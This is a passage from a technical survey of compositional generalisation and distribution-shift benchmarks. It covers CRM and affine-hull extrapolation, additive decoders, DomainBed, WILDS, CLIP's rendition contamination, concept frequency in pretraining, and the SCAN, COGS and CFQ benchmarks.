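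### How far the extrapolation reaches

To find out which combinations we can reach like this, write each one as a list of zeros and ones with a place for every attribute value. With the places in the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, the missing combination is

(1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0).

The discrete affine hull of the training combinations contains every combination that is a weighted sum of them with weights adding up to 1. The weights here are 1, 1 and −1. Because weights can be negative, this hull is larger than a convex hull.

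For two attributes, the hull is easy to find by drawing the combinations as cells of a grid and linking any two observed cells that share a row or a column. The hull contains every cell where a row and a column of the same linked cluster cross. Suppose a training set contains cat photographs, dog photographs, cat sketches and oil paintings of horses. The first three are linked, so the hull includes dog sketches. The horse paintings share neither an animal nor a medium with the rest, so the hull excludes oil paintings of cats, even though both cats and oil paintings occurred in training.

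CRM's assumption is enough to determine the distribution for every combination in the hull. Suppose a model with additive energies matches the true distribution for every training combination. Taking logarithms shows that, for each of these combinations, the model's total energy differs from the true total only by a constant that doesn't depend on the picture. For any combination in the hull, the model's energy and the true energy are weighted sums of their own training totals, with the same weights, so they also differ only by a constant. N(z) absorbs that constant, so the two distributions are identical.

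The argument fails outside the hull. Adding any function α(x) to the energy of "horse" and subtracting it from the energy of "oil painting" leaves the total for oil paintings of horses unchanged, and no other training combination involves either value. But the energy for an oil painting of a cat changes by −α(x), which could be anything. Mahajan and colleagues use this construction to prove, for two attributes, that additive energies alone guarantee nothing outside the hull.

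### Training a classifier with CRM

Learning p(x | z) directly would require N(z), which is an integral over all possible pictures. CRM avoids this by training a classifier.

1. Count how often each combination occurs in training to estimate its probability p(z).
2. Train a network to predict the whole combination. For each picture, the network outputs one energy per attribute value, and the score of combination z is −energy(x, z) + log p(z) − B(z), where B(z) is a learned constant for that combination.
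3. Calculate a new constant B*(z) for every combination, including the missing ones. It is the logarithm of the average, over the training pictures, of exp(−energy(x, z)) / Σ exp(−energy(x, z′) + log p(z′) − B(z′)), where the sum runs over the training combinations z′.
4. In use, replace B with B*, and replace p(z) with the expected proportions, or with equal ones if nobody knows them. To predict only the bird, add up the probabilities over all backgrounds.

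The third step estimates log N(z) for combinations that have no pictures. The denominator is proportional to the probability of picture x in training, so dividing by it reweights the training pictures to represent all possible pictures. Formally, this requires every combination to give every possible picture a nonzero probability.

To test CRM, Mahajan and colleagues took five datasets, removed one combination at a time from the training and validation data, and left the test data unchanged. A sixth dataset, NICO++, already lacked 23 of its 360 combinations in training. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst combination, averaged over the different missing combinations.

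| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Best other method | CRM | CRM with nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 43.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift: cat or dog | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | 55.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
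| NICO++: 60 classes in 6 contexts | 35.3% | 36.7% | 40.3% | 39.0% |

CRM did best on every dataset, though its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the standard error of 4.3 points. It was not always best on average accuracy. Using B instead of the recalculated constants, B*, lowered accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination from 78.7% to 55.7%. On CelebA, CRM's lead over the next-best method grew from 14 to 28.9 points when the researchers used five attributes instead of two.

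All the methods started from pretrained networks. The missing combinations were therefore absent from the fine-tuning data, but not necessarily from pretraining.

CRM needs labels for every attribute in the training data, including the background. Those labels are enough to check whether a missing combination is inside the hull, but there is no direct way to check whether energies are additive for a combination without data. The best available test is to withhold a known combination and predict it, as these benchmarks do, though success on one combination doesn't guarantee success on another.

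### When the rule of combination is known

Sometimes we know how the parts combine, and the rule needn't be addition. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study data of the form

x = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each function φ produces one component from its attributes and C combines the components. In their example, a graphics program draws two simple shapes, called sprites, and lays one over the other.

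A model that fits the training data provably gets every new combination right when several conditions hold. The model must use the correct function C for combining the parts, the functions must be smooth, and the true and learned components must agree at one starting point. Every value of every part must occur somewhere in training, and the training data must vary enough to reveal each component completely. For example, if two overlapping sprites always sit in nearly the same place, the front one always hides the same part of the back one, so the training images never show what that part looks like. Together, the images must show every pixel of each back sprite at least once.

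In their experiment, a network received the position, shape, size and colour of both sprites and had to produce the image. During training, only one sprite varied at a time, while the other kept a standard form. The measure was R², which is 1 for a perfect image and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on the kinds of combination it had trained on, but −0.50 on a test covering all combinations. A model with C built in scored 0.96 and 0.95 respectively. The ordinary network scored 0.93 when the training images were a random sample of all combinations, so it could learn the task and failed only because combinations were missing.

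With labelled attributes, we can check whether every value occurred in training. It is realistic to assume that we know C for a graphics program, but much less so for photographs, where objects cast shadows on each other.

### From about D tasks to Dᵀ tasks

Tasks, like inputs, can be compositional. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks made of T steps, each of which uses one of D operations, so there are Dᵀ possible tasks. The paper proves that a suitable learner trained on about D ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks can identify a new one with at most a 2% chance of failure. With ten operations and four steps, that means about 83 training tasks out of 10,000.

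The number comes mainly from the need to see every operation at every step. After n random tasks, the chance that a given operation has never occurred at a given step is (1 − 1/D)ⁿ. For n = D ln(100DT), this is at most 1/(100DT). There are DT pairs of operation and step, so the chance that at least one pair is missing is at most 1%.

If we could choose the tasks, ten would be enough to cover all 40 pairs, whereas an additive function of the same size needs 37 measurements, because here the learner sees the output of every step instead of only a total. The theorem also assumes unlimited examples of each training task and operations whose outputs differ detectably. The learner still needs worked examples of a new task to find out which operations that task uses, so this is few-shot as well as compositional generalisation.

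The theorem shows that such a learner exists but doesn't show that a transformer is one, so Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on parity tasks. Each task has some secret positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. The model must work out the rule from examples. Transformers trained to give only the final answer did barely better than chance on new tasks, however many tasks they had trained on. Transformers that wrote out the running answer after each secret position generalised very well. With 15 bits and seven secret positions there are 6,435 tasks, and training on about 122 of them gave more than 95% accuracy on new ones.

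The choice of training tasks can prevent this. With 10 bits and three secret positions, the researchers removed every task whose second secret position was bit 5. Accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, roughly chance, even though bit 5 still appeared in other places in the training tasks. When they instead removed every task that used both bit 4 and bit 6, accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2%. The part the transformer needed to see in training was therefore bit 5 in second place, not just bit 5 in any place.

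We can list the operations in an artificial task and check that each one occurs at each step. For most real tasks, nobody has such a list, and it is unclear whether a short one exists.

### Predicting interactions

All these results assume that a missing combination brings no new interaction. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by generalising the affine-hull condition to models with interactions up to a known order. Suppose an experimenter can switch each of ten treatments on or off, giving 1,024 combinations. If treatments interact only in pairs, then 56 combinations (the untreated case, the ten single treatments and the 45 pairs) determine all the others. This holds for interactions in the log-probability of the hidden variables that generate the data. A three-way interaction would cause the same problem as the two-way interaction at (2, 2),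 because none of the 56 combinations would reveal it.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, try something that sounds impossible: predicting how two drugs interact from experiments with one drug at a time. Their method, DExtrI, uses the random variation in the outcomes. Its model is

Y = Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ g_k(β_k · x + h_k(ε)),

where the x_j are doses, β_k · x is a weighted sum of them, and ε is random noise. The noise is inside the curve g_k, so it moves the outcome along the same curve as a second drug would.

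For example, let Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where x₁ and x₂ are the doses of two drugs and ε has a median of 0. The median outcome is 1 without drugs and about 2.7 with one unit of either drug. Adding the two effects predicts 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4 for both together, but the true median is 7.4. The single-drug data give some evidence of this, because one unit of either drug multiplies every outcome by 2.7 and so widens the spread. The spread would stay the same if the drug added a fixed amount.

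This clue is reliable only if the model is correct. The outcome exp(x₁ + ε) + exp(x₂ + ε) − exp(ε) has the same distribution whenever one dose is zero, but its median with both drugs is 4.4. DExtrI's assumptions exclude this alternative, and single-drug data can't show whether that exclusion is justified. The proof also requires the interaction part to increase steadily with the noise, and the curves to have particular mathematical forms. The neural networks used in practice don't enforce all of these conditions.

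DExtrI's results on real drugs were mixed. On the O'Neil cancer screen, Šola and colleagues trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and tested on 358,560 measurements of combinations. DExtrI's mean squared error, in units of the variance of the training outcomes, was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for an additive neural network. On the larger ALMANAC screen, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 compared with DExtrI's 0.82. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks that involved predicting how well a neural network would perform with new combinations of training settings.

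### Finding the parts in raw data

In nearly all of this work, somebody supplies the parts: the labels for bird and background, the attributes of the sprites, the output of each step, or the doses. A model that starts from raw images has to find the parts itself. Suppose each image shows two balls, at heights h₁ and h₂. A model could describe the image by these heights, or by their average and their difference. Either pair of numbers determines the image, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't show which pair the model uses. Hidden variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them, apart from harmless changes such as swapping their names.

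As with the crayon drawings earlier, the choice of description affects what counts as a new combination. Suppose the heights run from 0 to 1 and the two balls are never both in the upper half during training. An image with both balls at 0.9 is then a new combination of familiar heights, but its average height of 0.9 is a new value, because no training image had an average above 0.75.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, show that a model can sometimes find the right description without labels. They train an encoder, which turns an image into a few numbers, together with a decoder, which turns the numbers back into an image. The decoder is additive if its output is a sum of separate images, one for each block of numbers:

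f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

They prove that if the true images are also sums of this kind, a perfect reconstruction of the training images forces each block to describe exactly one object. The two other main conditions are that the training positions form one connected region and that the image changes in a sufficiently nonlinear way as an object moves. If the image were a linear function of the heights, a decoder based on their average and difference would also be additive, so a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that the blocks describe the individual heights.

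Under the same conditions, the decoder also draws the correct image for any combination of positions that the objects took separately in training. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation. It requires more than finding the parts, because a decoder could represent each ball by its own height and still draw the wrong image when both are high, unless something such as additivity restricts how it combines them.

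They tested this on small images of two balls that were never both in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw both balls high, but an unrestricted decoder could not. On these new images, the correlation between the learned and true heights was 89.5% for the additive model and 73.7% for the unrestricted one. Both models had reconstructed the training images very accurately, so low training error wasn't enough to tell which had found the parts.

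Real scenes often violate the assumptions behind additive decoders. When one ball is in front of another, the image is no longer a sum of separate images of each ball, and Lachapelle and colleagues left such images out of the dataset in which the balls moved in two directions. Many practical systems handle overlap by assigning each pixel to an object, but an additive decoder cannot represent that step. The theory also requires a fixed number of objects, and someone has to decide how to divide the latent variables into blocks. Wiedemer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was still little evidence that methods for separating objects or attributes substantially improve generalisation.

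## Benchmarks for distribution shift, before and after web-scale training

The guarantees in the previous section depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check for real photographs, recordings or text. Researchers therefore also measure generalisation directly, using benchmarks whose training and test data come from different sources. The results are harder to interpret for web-trained models, because their training data may already include material from the test source.

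### Leaving a domain out

On datasets with several domains, researchers usually hold out one domain for testing. With the four styles of PACS, they train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each style has been held out once. The score is the average of the four accuracies.

Averages can hide failures, so some benchmarks report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group of test examples the model handles worst. For example, a model might classify satellite images from five regions with 70% accuracy in four and 30% in the fifth. If the fifth region supplies only 2% of the images, the overall accuracy is 69.2%, but the worst-group accuracy is 30%. However, estimates from small groups are noisy. With 100 images from the fifth region, the standard error of its accuracy is almost five percentage points.

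A benchmark also needs a rule about which data a researcher may use to choose the final model. Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, and different settings produce different models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets and supports three rules:

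- Training-domain validation: set aside part of each training domain (20%, according to *SAND-mask* (2021), which tests a new method on DomainBed) and keep the model that does best on it.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: train on all but one of the training domains, validate on the remaining one, repeat for each, and keep the settings with the best average.
- Test-domain validation: keep the model that does best on data from the test domain itself. DomainBed calls this an "oracle", because a real user wouldn't have those data.

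*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* shows how much the model-selection rule affects reported accuracy. Ordinary training (ERM) averaged 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with cross-validation and 68.9% with test-domain validation. A new method that scored 68% with test-domain validation would therefore seem better than ERM if compared with the 67.0% figure, although ERM scored 68.9% under the same rule.

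In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) points out that even DomainBed's stricter rules can leak test-domain information, because researchers may already have used test-domain results to choose the range of settings to search. The protocol also allows different settings for each test domain, whereas a deployed model has to handle every new domain with the same settings.

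### What happened to the specialised methods

Before DomainBed, many papers reported that methods designed for domain generalisation beat ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen algorithms, including the invariance methods described earlier, under the same conditions, and none beat a carefully tuned ERM by more than one point on average. This suggests that much of the reported progress came from weak baselines and inconsistent tests, though it doesn't prove that no method can help.

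*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four of the DomainBed datasets. Ordinary training (ERM) averages 59.8% with ResNet-50, an older image network, and 61.9% with a small transformer. The paper's method, MESSI, averages 66.2% with the same transformer. It adds specialised subnetworks, called experts, and aligns features only between domains that use the same expert. On PACS, MESSI beats ERM by 4.7 points, but ordinary training of a network with experts already gives 2.9 of those points, so more than half of the gain comes from the architecture.

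*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers six datasets. The team trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods, using training-domain validation throughout. The table shows average accuracy on domains left out of training. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on the test domain, as an estimate of what is achievable.

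| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults, where the best method gains eight points. The best method also differs between tasks. MBCD did best on the kitchens and worst on the motors, where it fell below ERM. The table shows the gain from whichever method did best on each test, which overstates the gain to expect from a method chosen in advance.

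### WILDS and the ImageNet variants

WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. In Camelyon17, a model detects tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. In iWildCam, it identifies animals in pictures from cameras at new locations. In FMoW, it classifies buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, and the main score is its accuracy in the region where it is least accurate.

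Other tests start from a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes, and change the test images:

| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating the original procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
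| ObjectNet | Household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places |

ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular network had misclassified, so the low scores of similar networks are partly a result of that selection.

### Accuracy on the line

How much does a better score on the original test set help under a shift? In 2021, John Miller and colleagues plotted the two accuracies for many models and found that the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, describe this result, "accuracy on the line", and reproduce it on several datasets. The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, they found

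Φ⁻¹(accuracy on V2) ≈ 0.946 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ImageNet) − 0.309.

Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rises almost linearly with accuracy on ImageNet, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would mean that every model lies exactly on the line). A model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 57% on ImageNet-V2, and one with 80% should get about 69%. Both lose more than ten points, but the more accurate model remains more accurate.

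The line for ordinary models can be used to separate robustness from general accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far its score under the shift lies above that line. If a new model gets 80% on ImageNet and 73% on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness is about four points. If a model improves from 57% to 69% on ImageNet-V2 only by moving along the line, its effective robustness has not increased.

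The relation doesn't hold on every dataset. The R² is 0.998 on FMoW, but 0.738 on iWildCam and only 0.263 on Camelyon17, where accuracy at the training hospitals is a poor predictor of accuracy at a new one. Baek and colleagues also found a way to check whether the linear relation holds without labels from the new distribution, by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer before and after the shift. When accuracy followed a line, so did this agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On those datasets, they could predict a network's accuracy under the shift to within about two percentage points on average.

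### When better models do worse

The relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy under the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training set contains wrong labels that the model fits exactly, and the model can also use features that are irrelevant to the true label or only accidentally associated with it.

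To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use some peculiarity of that example. Relying on one such peculiarity may do little harm on similar data, but a shift can change many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a correct answer with a score of 1, and any score below 0 is wrong. The classifier uses k irrelevant features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the shift lowers each of these features by 1. The score falls by 0.1k, so it is still 0.5 with 5 irrelevant features but −1 with 20. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers, with random shifts that tend to push the score in the wrong direction.

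They tested this on a version of FMoW in which the region was associated with the label during training. With 50% random label noise, networks that fitted every training label showed the reversal. The relation was positive without noise, and weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. In a simpler linear experiment, more training data improved accuracy on the original distribution but reduced it under the shift, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. Collecting more data therefore doesn't always help under a shift, although most datasets have far less than 50% label noise.

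### CLIP and the renditions in its training data

CLIP seemed to have far more effective robustness than any earlier model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both got 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP got 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch to the ResNet's 25.2%, and 88.9% on ImageNet-R to the ResNet's 37.7%.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain the difference. It starts from a 2022 result by Alex Fang and colleagues, who attributed CLIP's robustness to its training distribution rather than to the size of its dataset, its use of language or its training objective. This could mean that CLIP learned to recognise objects in any style from a great variety of photographs, or simply that it trained on many sketches and paintings.

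Mayilvahanan and other colleagues had already tested a narrower explanation in 2023, that CLIP's training data contained exact or near copies of test images (sample contamination). They removed the images most similar to six test sets from LAION-200M, about 200 million captioned web images, and trained CLIP on the rest. The model still generalised well, so near-duplicates alone could not explain CLIP's scores.

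The later study examined domain contamination, meaning training images that share the style of the test images but not their content. Removing near-copies of the test sketches leaves most other sketches in the training data. To find such images, the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, plus 1,000 from each of twelve test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting images with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images to sort the whole collection, and accepted an image only at a confidence level that gave 98% precision on validation data, meaning that 98% of the images accepted for a category belonged to it.

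At this strict level, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the collection from the 2023 experiment. The two findings are therefore compatible, because the 2023 experiment removed the close copies but left roughly three quarters of the identifiable renditions.

The classifier for natural images selected about 57 million images, which became a training set called LAION-Natural. The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on this set and on others of the same size. Several test sets also contained images of the wrong style, so the researchers removed those images.

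| Training set, 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. The model kept its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet but lost much of it on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Some transfer between styles remained, since accuracy on renditions was still above the less than 1% expected from guessing among hundreds of classes. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

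The true effect may be slightly larger, because LAION-Natural probably still contains a few renditions. On a separate test sample, about 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural had a different label. The models are small by current standards, but the relative loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the loss to persist at larger scales, though they did not test this. Results from the controlled mixtures of Kempf and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest that the styles and classes in the training data matter.

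### How often "zero-shot" concepts occur in training

Pretraining data can contain a test's classes as well as its styles. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often the concepts in "zero-shot" tests occur in pretraining data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of classification, image retrieval and image generation. They looked for each concept in five pretraining datasets, using word searches for the captions and an automatic tagging model for the images. They counted an example only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image.

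Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples).

Suppose accuracy is 30% for concepts with 100 examples and 40% for those with 1,000. The formula then predicts 50% for concepts with 10,000 examples and 60% for those with 100,000. Each additional ten percentage points requires ten times as many examples, hence the "exponential data" in the title.

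Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because more of the training images for those concepts resemble test images. They removed from LAION-200M the 50 million images most similar to the test sets and trained a new model. Its accuracy was substantially lower, but the relation between concept frequency and accuracy remained. The relation also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, where concepts were distributed differently than on the web.

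These results still compare different concepts rather than varying the frequency of one, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A worm snake, for instance, is rarer online than a dog and also easier to confuse with its relatives. The evidence therefore better supports using the formula to describe which concepts a model handles well than to predict how much more pictures of worm snakes would help.

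More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts also tended to be rare in different web datasets, so combining datasets may not fix the shortage. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the worm snake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, though the gap was smaller for the larger models.

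These tests are therefore not zero-shot in the original sense. Udandarao and colleagues show that many of the tested concepts were in the pretraining data and that their frequency there predicts the model's score. Their results don't show that a model can never recognise a concept absent from that data, because showing that would require a different test.

### Looking for harder test items

If web-trained models have already seen most of the familiar domains, they can instead be tested on items that pretraining did not cover well. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided five DomainBed datasets in this way. They scored each image by how closely a pretrained CLIP model matched it with its label. They removed images with very low scores, which often had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often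 contained the label as text. Of the remaining images, they called those with higher scores "in-pretraining" and those with lower scores "out-of-pretraining".

They then fine-tuned the CLIP model with various methods and tested it on domains left out of fine-tuning:

| Model | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
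| CLIPood, a recent specialised method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the model worse, so DomainBed's original conclusion doesn't apply unchanged to web-trained models. CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state, did much better than ERM on both groups.

The names of the groups are too strong, because a poor match does not establish that an image's subject or style was missing from pretraining. An image may match poorly because its object is small or surrounded by clutter. Even the model that had trained on the test domain did 15 points worse on the poorly matched images, so part of the difference is that those images are harder. But difficulty doesn't seem to explain everything, since CLIPood was 6 points behind that model on the well-matched images and 19 points behind on the others. The largest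 gaps came from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera pictures. Without it, CLIPood was less than 1 point behind on well-matched images and about 8 points behind on poorly matched ones.

A more direct approach is to make a model forget a domain. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP to make its internal features for DomainNet pictures indistinguishable from those for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other images. The resulting model scored 45.5% on DomainNet sketches, compared with 57.2% for a model given only the ordinary training. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 48.8% compared with 52.0%, so the procedure damaged some general abilities and is only a rough substitute for training without the domain.

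*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of poorly matched items to models that answer questions about images. It has about 40,000 pairs of a photograph and a category, taken from collections of everyday and street scenes. For each pair, the model must say whether the photograph contains an object of that category. A pair counts as out of distribution if an image-text model gives it a low matching score or ranks another category above the correct one. The hard group consists of pairs that meet this definition with both CLIP and BLIP-2. Most of the question-answering models tested were 20 to 30 points less accurate on the hard group than on ordinary pairs, and GPT-4o lost 26 points.

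Like ImageNet-A, OODBench selects items that other models handled badly, so their difficulty is expected. The objects are mostly common ones that are small, peripheral or oddly shaped. Lin and colleagues argue that such cases count as out of distribution because they receive little attention during training, and they estimate that similar pairs make up a negligible share of the training data of open models. This is a reasonable definition of a weak spot, but it is much looser than requiring that a case have zero probability in training. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores shouldn't be taken as current.

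### Is broad coverage a fair way to be robust?

One reply is that contamination by style is not cheating. Someone who needs a classifier for sketches should train it on sketches, and a model that has seen nearly every style will rarely meet a new one. In the experiment with LAION-Natural, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point, which is a very good result for a user.

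MMDG-Bench offers some support for this view. Without training on any of the benchmark's domains, a large CLIP model scored 91.1% on actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures. The best specialised method scored 71.0%, and even a model trained on the test domain scored only 92.8%. Dong and colleagues credit web-scale pretraining that covers such changes of style. This is plausible, although the models differ in more than their training data.

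The reply applies only to domain contamination. If the test images themselves were in the training data, the score may overstate how well the model does even on other sketches. Even on this view, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch is evidence about sketches, not about other new styles or settings. On the kitchen videos, which show fine-grained actions from the cook's point of view, the best web-trained model in MMDG-Bench got 39.7%, while ERM trained on other kitchens got 59.8%. These models could not take some of the motor-fault data, such as vibration signals, as input.

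## Benchmarks for compositional generalisation

A compositional benchmark holds out combinations of parts but keeps every part in the training set, whereas the benchmarks in the previous section hold out a source of data, such as one hospital or one style of picture. The designer of a compositional benchmark therefore has to know what the parts are. That is easiest in an artificial language, where the designer writes the grammar and a computer can list every sentence.

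### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known example, SCAN, in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. The commands use 13 words, the outputs use six actions, and the grammar generates 20,910 commands. Some of the simpler ones are:

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
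| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| walk around left | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK |

The words "and" and "after" join two such commands.

In a random split, the test commands are new, but their pieces occur in many training commands. The best recurrent network (an older type that processes a sequence one word at a time) got 99.8% of these test commands completely right. Training on 4% of all commands was enough to get about 93% right.

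The "jump" split is much harder. The training set contains "jump" only as a command by itself, along with all the commands that use the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The test set consists of the longer commands with "jump". The best network on this split got 1.2% of them right, and the network that did best across all the experiments got 0.08%. In the latter network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but the representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command. This may be why what the network had learned about "walk twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

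The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave about 90% accuracy. The action LTURN also occurs in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", so the training data included many examples of it within longer sequences. The network's remaining mistakes were strange. In a typical run, it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

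The length split puts commands with outputs of up to 22 actions in the training set and those with 24 to 48 actions in the test set. All the words and modifiers in the test set also occur in training, but the best network got only 20.8% of the test commands right.

### COGS and CFQ

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, uses something closer to ordinary English. A model translates each sentence into a logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", Fu and Liu give

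cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄),

which means that x₁, a hedgehog, did the eating and x₄, the cake, got eaten. The split leaves systematic gaps in the training data. For example, "hedgehog" may occur in training only as the subject of a sentence and in the test as the object. Kim and Linzen's networks got at least 96% right on ordinary test sentences but between 16% and 35% on the ones that fill the gaps.

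CFQ, which Daniel Keysers and colleagues introduced in the same year, asks a model to translate questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. Its designers did not choose the missing combinations by hand. They searched for splits in which the parts, called atoms, are about equally common in training and test, while the combinations, called compounds, differ as much as possible. If an item has frequency p in training and q in the test, the similarity of the two sets is

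C = Σ p^α × q^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The divergence is 1 − C.

Suppose half the training questions ask who directed a film and half ask who edited a series, while the test questions ask who directed a series and who edited a film. Each word is as common in the test set as in the training set, so the atom divergence is 0. The sets share no combination of verb and object, so the compound divergence is 1.

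Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes the measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. When α is 0.1, a compound that makes up 10% of the test set but only 1% of the training set adds 0.079 to the similarity, nearly as much as the 0.1 it would add if it also made up 10% of the training set. With α at 0.5, it would add only 0.032. In the three standard CFQ splits, the atom divergence is at most 0.02 and the compound divergence is about 0.7. The first networks tested on CFQ scored over 95% on a random split but averaged below 20% on these three.

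### How later systems solved them

Researchers have since solved SCAN and nearly solved COGS and CFQ by changing the architecture, the training data or the prompt. On SCAN, several systems reached 100% by inferring grammar rules in symbolic form. A system that searches for rules such as "translate 'x twice' by repeating the translation of x" already assumes the kind of structure that SCAN tests. Less specialised changes helped less. Hupkes and colleagues mention a 2019 result in which convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones, but their errors showed no systematic pattern.

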